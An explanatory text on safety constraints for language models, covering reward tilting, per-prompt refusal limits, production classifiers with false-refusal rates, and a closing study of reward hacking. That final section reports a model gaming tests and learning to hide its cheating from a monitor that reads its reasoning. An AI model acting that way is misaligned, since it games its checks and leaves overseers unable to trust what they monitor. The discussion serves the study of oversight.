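Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, set a limit on average harm. They score each answer as

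helpfulness − λ × harm

and look for the λ at which the expected harm equals the limit. This is the exponential tilt from the hospital example, with a harm score in place of morphine. The search is easy because raising λ never raises the expected harm. It requires only a small set of calibration prompts with several sampled answers each, and no retraining.

The guarantee concerns how accurately the calibration finds λ. It assumes that the calibration prompts match those in use and that the helpfulness and harm scores have known limits. It applies to complete answers, and Chittepu and colleagues describe the token-by-token version as a heuristic. Even choosing the best of several complete answers only approximates the ideal tilt.

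In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, smaller values of λ led to answers that exceeded the limit on harm, while larger values gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. Selecting the best of several answers with the calibrated λ gave a better balance than the other decoding methods, although a model trained with Safe RLHF did better still. But when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, changing λ made little difference to its scores for helpfulness or harm. Chittepu and colleagues argue that these scores mix up the two qualities, since their correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized scoring models. That is plausible, but the specialized models come from the same line of research as the harm score that the method optimizes, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than an independent judge's would be.

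### Limits for each prompt

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still do much worse on some prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) formalizes this problem for fine-tuning, where a developer wants to teach a safe model a new task without making it less safe. For each prompt in a safety dataset, the paper measures *degradation*, or how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of the desired safe response.

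Suppose a developer allows an average degradation of 0.1 nats. The model could stay as safe as before on 98% of the prompts and degrade by 4 nats on the other 2%. The average would be 0.08 nats, which is within the limit, but the safe response to those 2% would be about 55 times less likely. In general, an average limit of μ lets a fraction α of the prompts degrade by more than τ whenever α × τ is less than μ.

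A *chance constraint* limits that fraction directly. In their main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab allow at most 5% of the safety prompts to degrade by more than 0.1 nats. Taken literally, this rule would also permit the example above, because it counts failures and ignores how bad they are. But training by gradient steps can't work with a simple count, so they replace it with a ramp:

average of max(1 + 10 × (degradation − 0.1), 0) must be at most 0.05

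With these numbers, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10 × degradation, so the rule requires the average degradation, with improvements counted as zero, to be at most 0.005 nats. The average in the example is 16 times this limit. The method as tested still limits an average, but it protects the worst prompts because the limit is very tight and improvements on easy prompts cannot offset losses on hard ones.

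During training, the method changes a step only if it would break the limit, and then makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The protection is exact only for very small steps and exact gradients, but real training estimates both the limit and the gradient from small batches. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data that was half harmful, and report that it consistently outperformed existing defenses.

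A stricter approach sets a limit for every prompt. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) train a model to stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model on ordinary requests, while requiring the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless one. The second requirement targets false refusals, the side effect that Gupta and colleagues measured after training models against jailbreaks.

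Each training prompt has its own penalty weight, which grows while the model violates that prompt's limit and shrinks once it complies. An average limit uses one weight for all prompts, so training the model to refuse the hardest ones also keeps pushing on easy ones it already refuses, which changes the model more than necessary. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with limits for each prompt refused 100% of held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or with the competing methods lowered the win rate by 9%.

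The 100% score needs qualification. Hounie and colleagues set aside 600 harmful prompts from three common categories: violence, financial crime and invasion of privacy. If these were the test prompts, a perfect score is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.5%. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". On a different dataset, a harm classifier rated 96% of the model's answers harmless. Limits on individual training prompts therefore carry over well to new prompts, but they are not hard constraints on the model's answers to those prompts.

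The win rate gives indirect evidence about false refusals. A model that refused an ordinary instruction would nearly always lose the comparison, so a drop of only 5% rules out frequent refusals of ordinary requests. The win rate is weaker evidence about harmless questions on dangerous-sounding topics, where false refusals are more likely. Some limits may be impossible to meet, for example when a prompt in the training data has the wrong label. Hounie and colleagues therefore offer a version that relaxes individual limits but penalizes each relaxation. This version kept the model even closer to the reference, but the share of answers rated harmless fell to between 60% and 77%.

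### Classifiers and fallback models in production

Developers of widely used models often add classifiers around the model instead of relying on its training alone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. These classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used one fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that read every exchange.

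Even at these low rates, most of the refusals are probably false alarms. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. Refusing an extra 0.38% of the million means 3,800 more refusals, at least 97% of them of harmless requests. At 0.05% there are 500 refusals, at least 80% of them of harmless requests. The real share of harmful requests could differ, but the refusal rate alone does not show how many refusals are justified.

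A system can reduce the harm of a false alarm by doing something milder than refusing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Suppose the strong model answers 90% of biology questions correctly and the weaker one 70%, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of these questions, as in the earlier example. Refusing the flagged questions lowers the share answered correctly from 90% to 63%, while sending them to the weaker model lowers it only to 84%.

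Unlike a ban, a fallback to a weaker model leaves the forbidden answer as likely as that model makes it, so it is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has effective safeguards of its own. Fallbacks therefore work better for restricting rare expertise, such as finding new flaws in software, than for restricting insults or threats, which a weak model can write just as easily. They also make the service less consistent, because two similar questions can get answers that differ in quality and in how well their confidence is calibrated if only one crosses the threshold that triggers the fallback.

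### Penalizing what developers can see

A classifier or a penalty can act only on what is observed. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which this limitation had a visible effect. During training on programming tasks, a model had learned to earn reward without doing the tasks properly, for example by making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model read the reasoning that the first model wrote before its answer, and the researchers lowered the reward when that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat.

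The model learned to hide its intentions but still took shortcuts at a significant rate. Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the shortcuts. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Suppose a model discusses and takes a shortcut in 20% of its attempts, takes one silently in 5%, and solves the task properly in 75%. If a rule against discussing shortcuts only filtered out the first group, silent shortcuts would make up 6.25% of the remaining attempts and proper solutions 93.75%. Training the model to follow the rule can produce a much worse result, because a silent shortcut may earn the same reward as a proper solution and require less work. The easiest change for the model to learn may be to keep taking the shortcut but stop mentioning it.

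The penalty in the OpenAI experiment was soft, so the result does not show how large the effect would be under a hard constraint. A ban on the same text would completely remove open discussion of shortcuts, but it would not make silent shortcuts less likely. Developers who want fewer shortcuts need to penalize the shortcuts, using tests that detect them in the finished work. If they leave the written reasoning unpenalized, they can still use it as evidence of shortcuts the tests miss.
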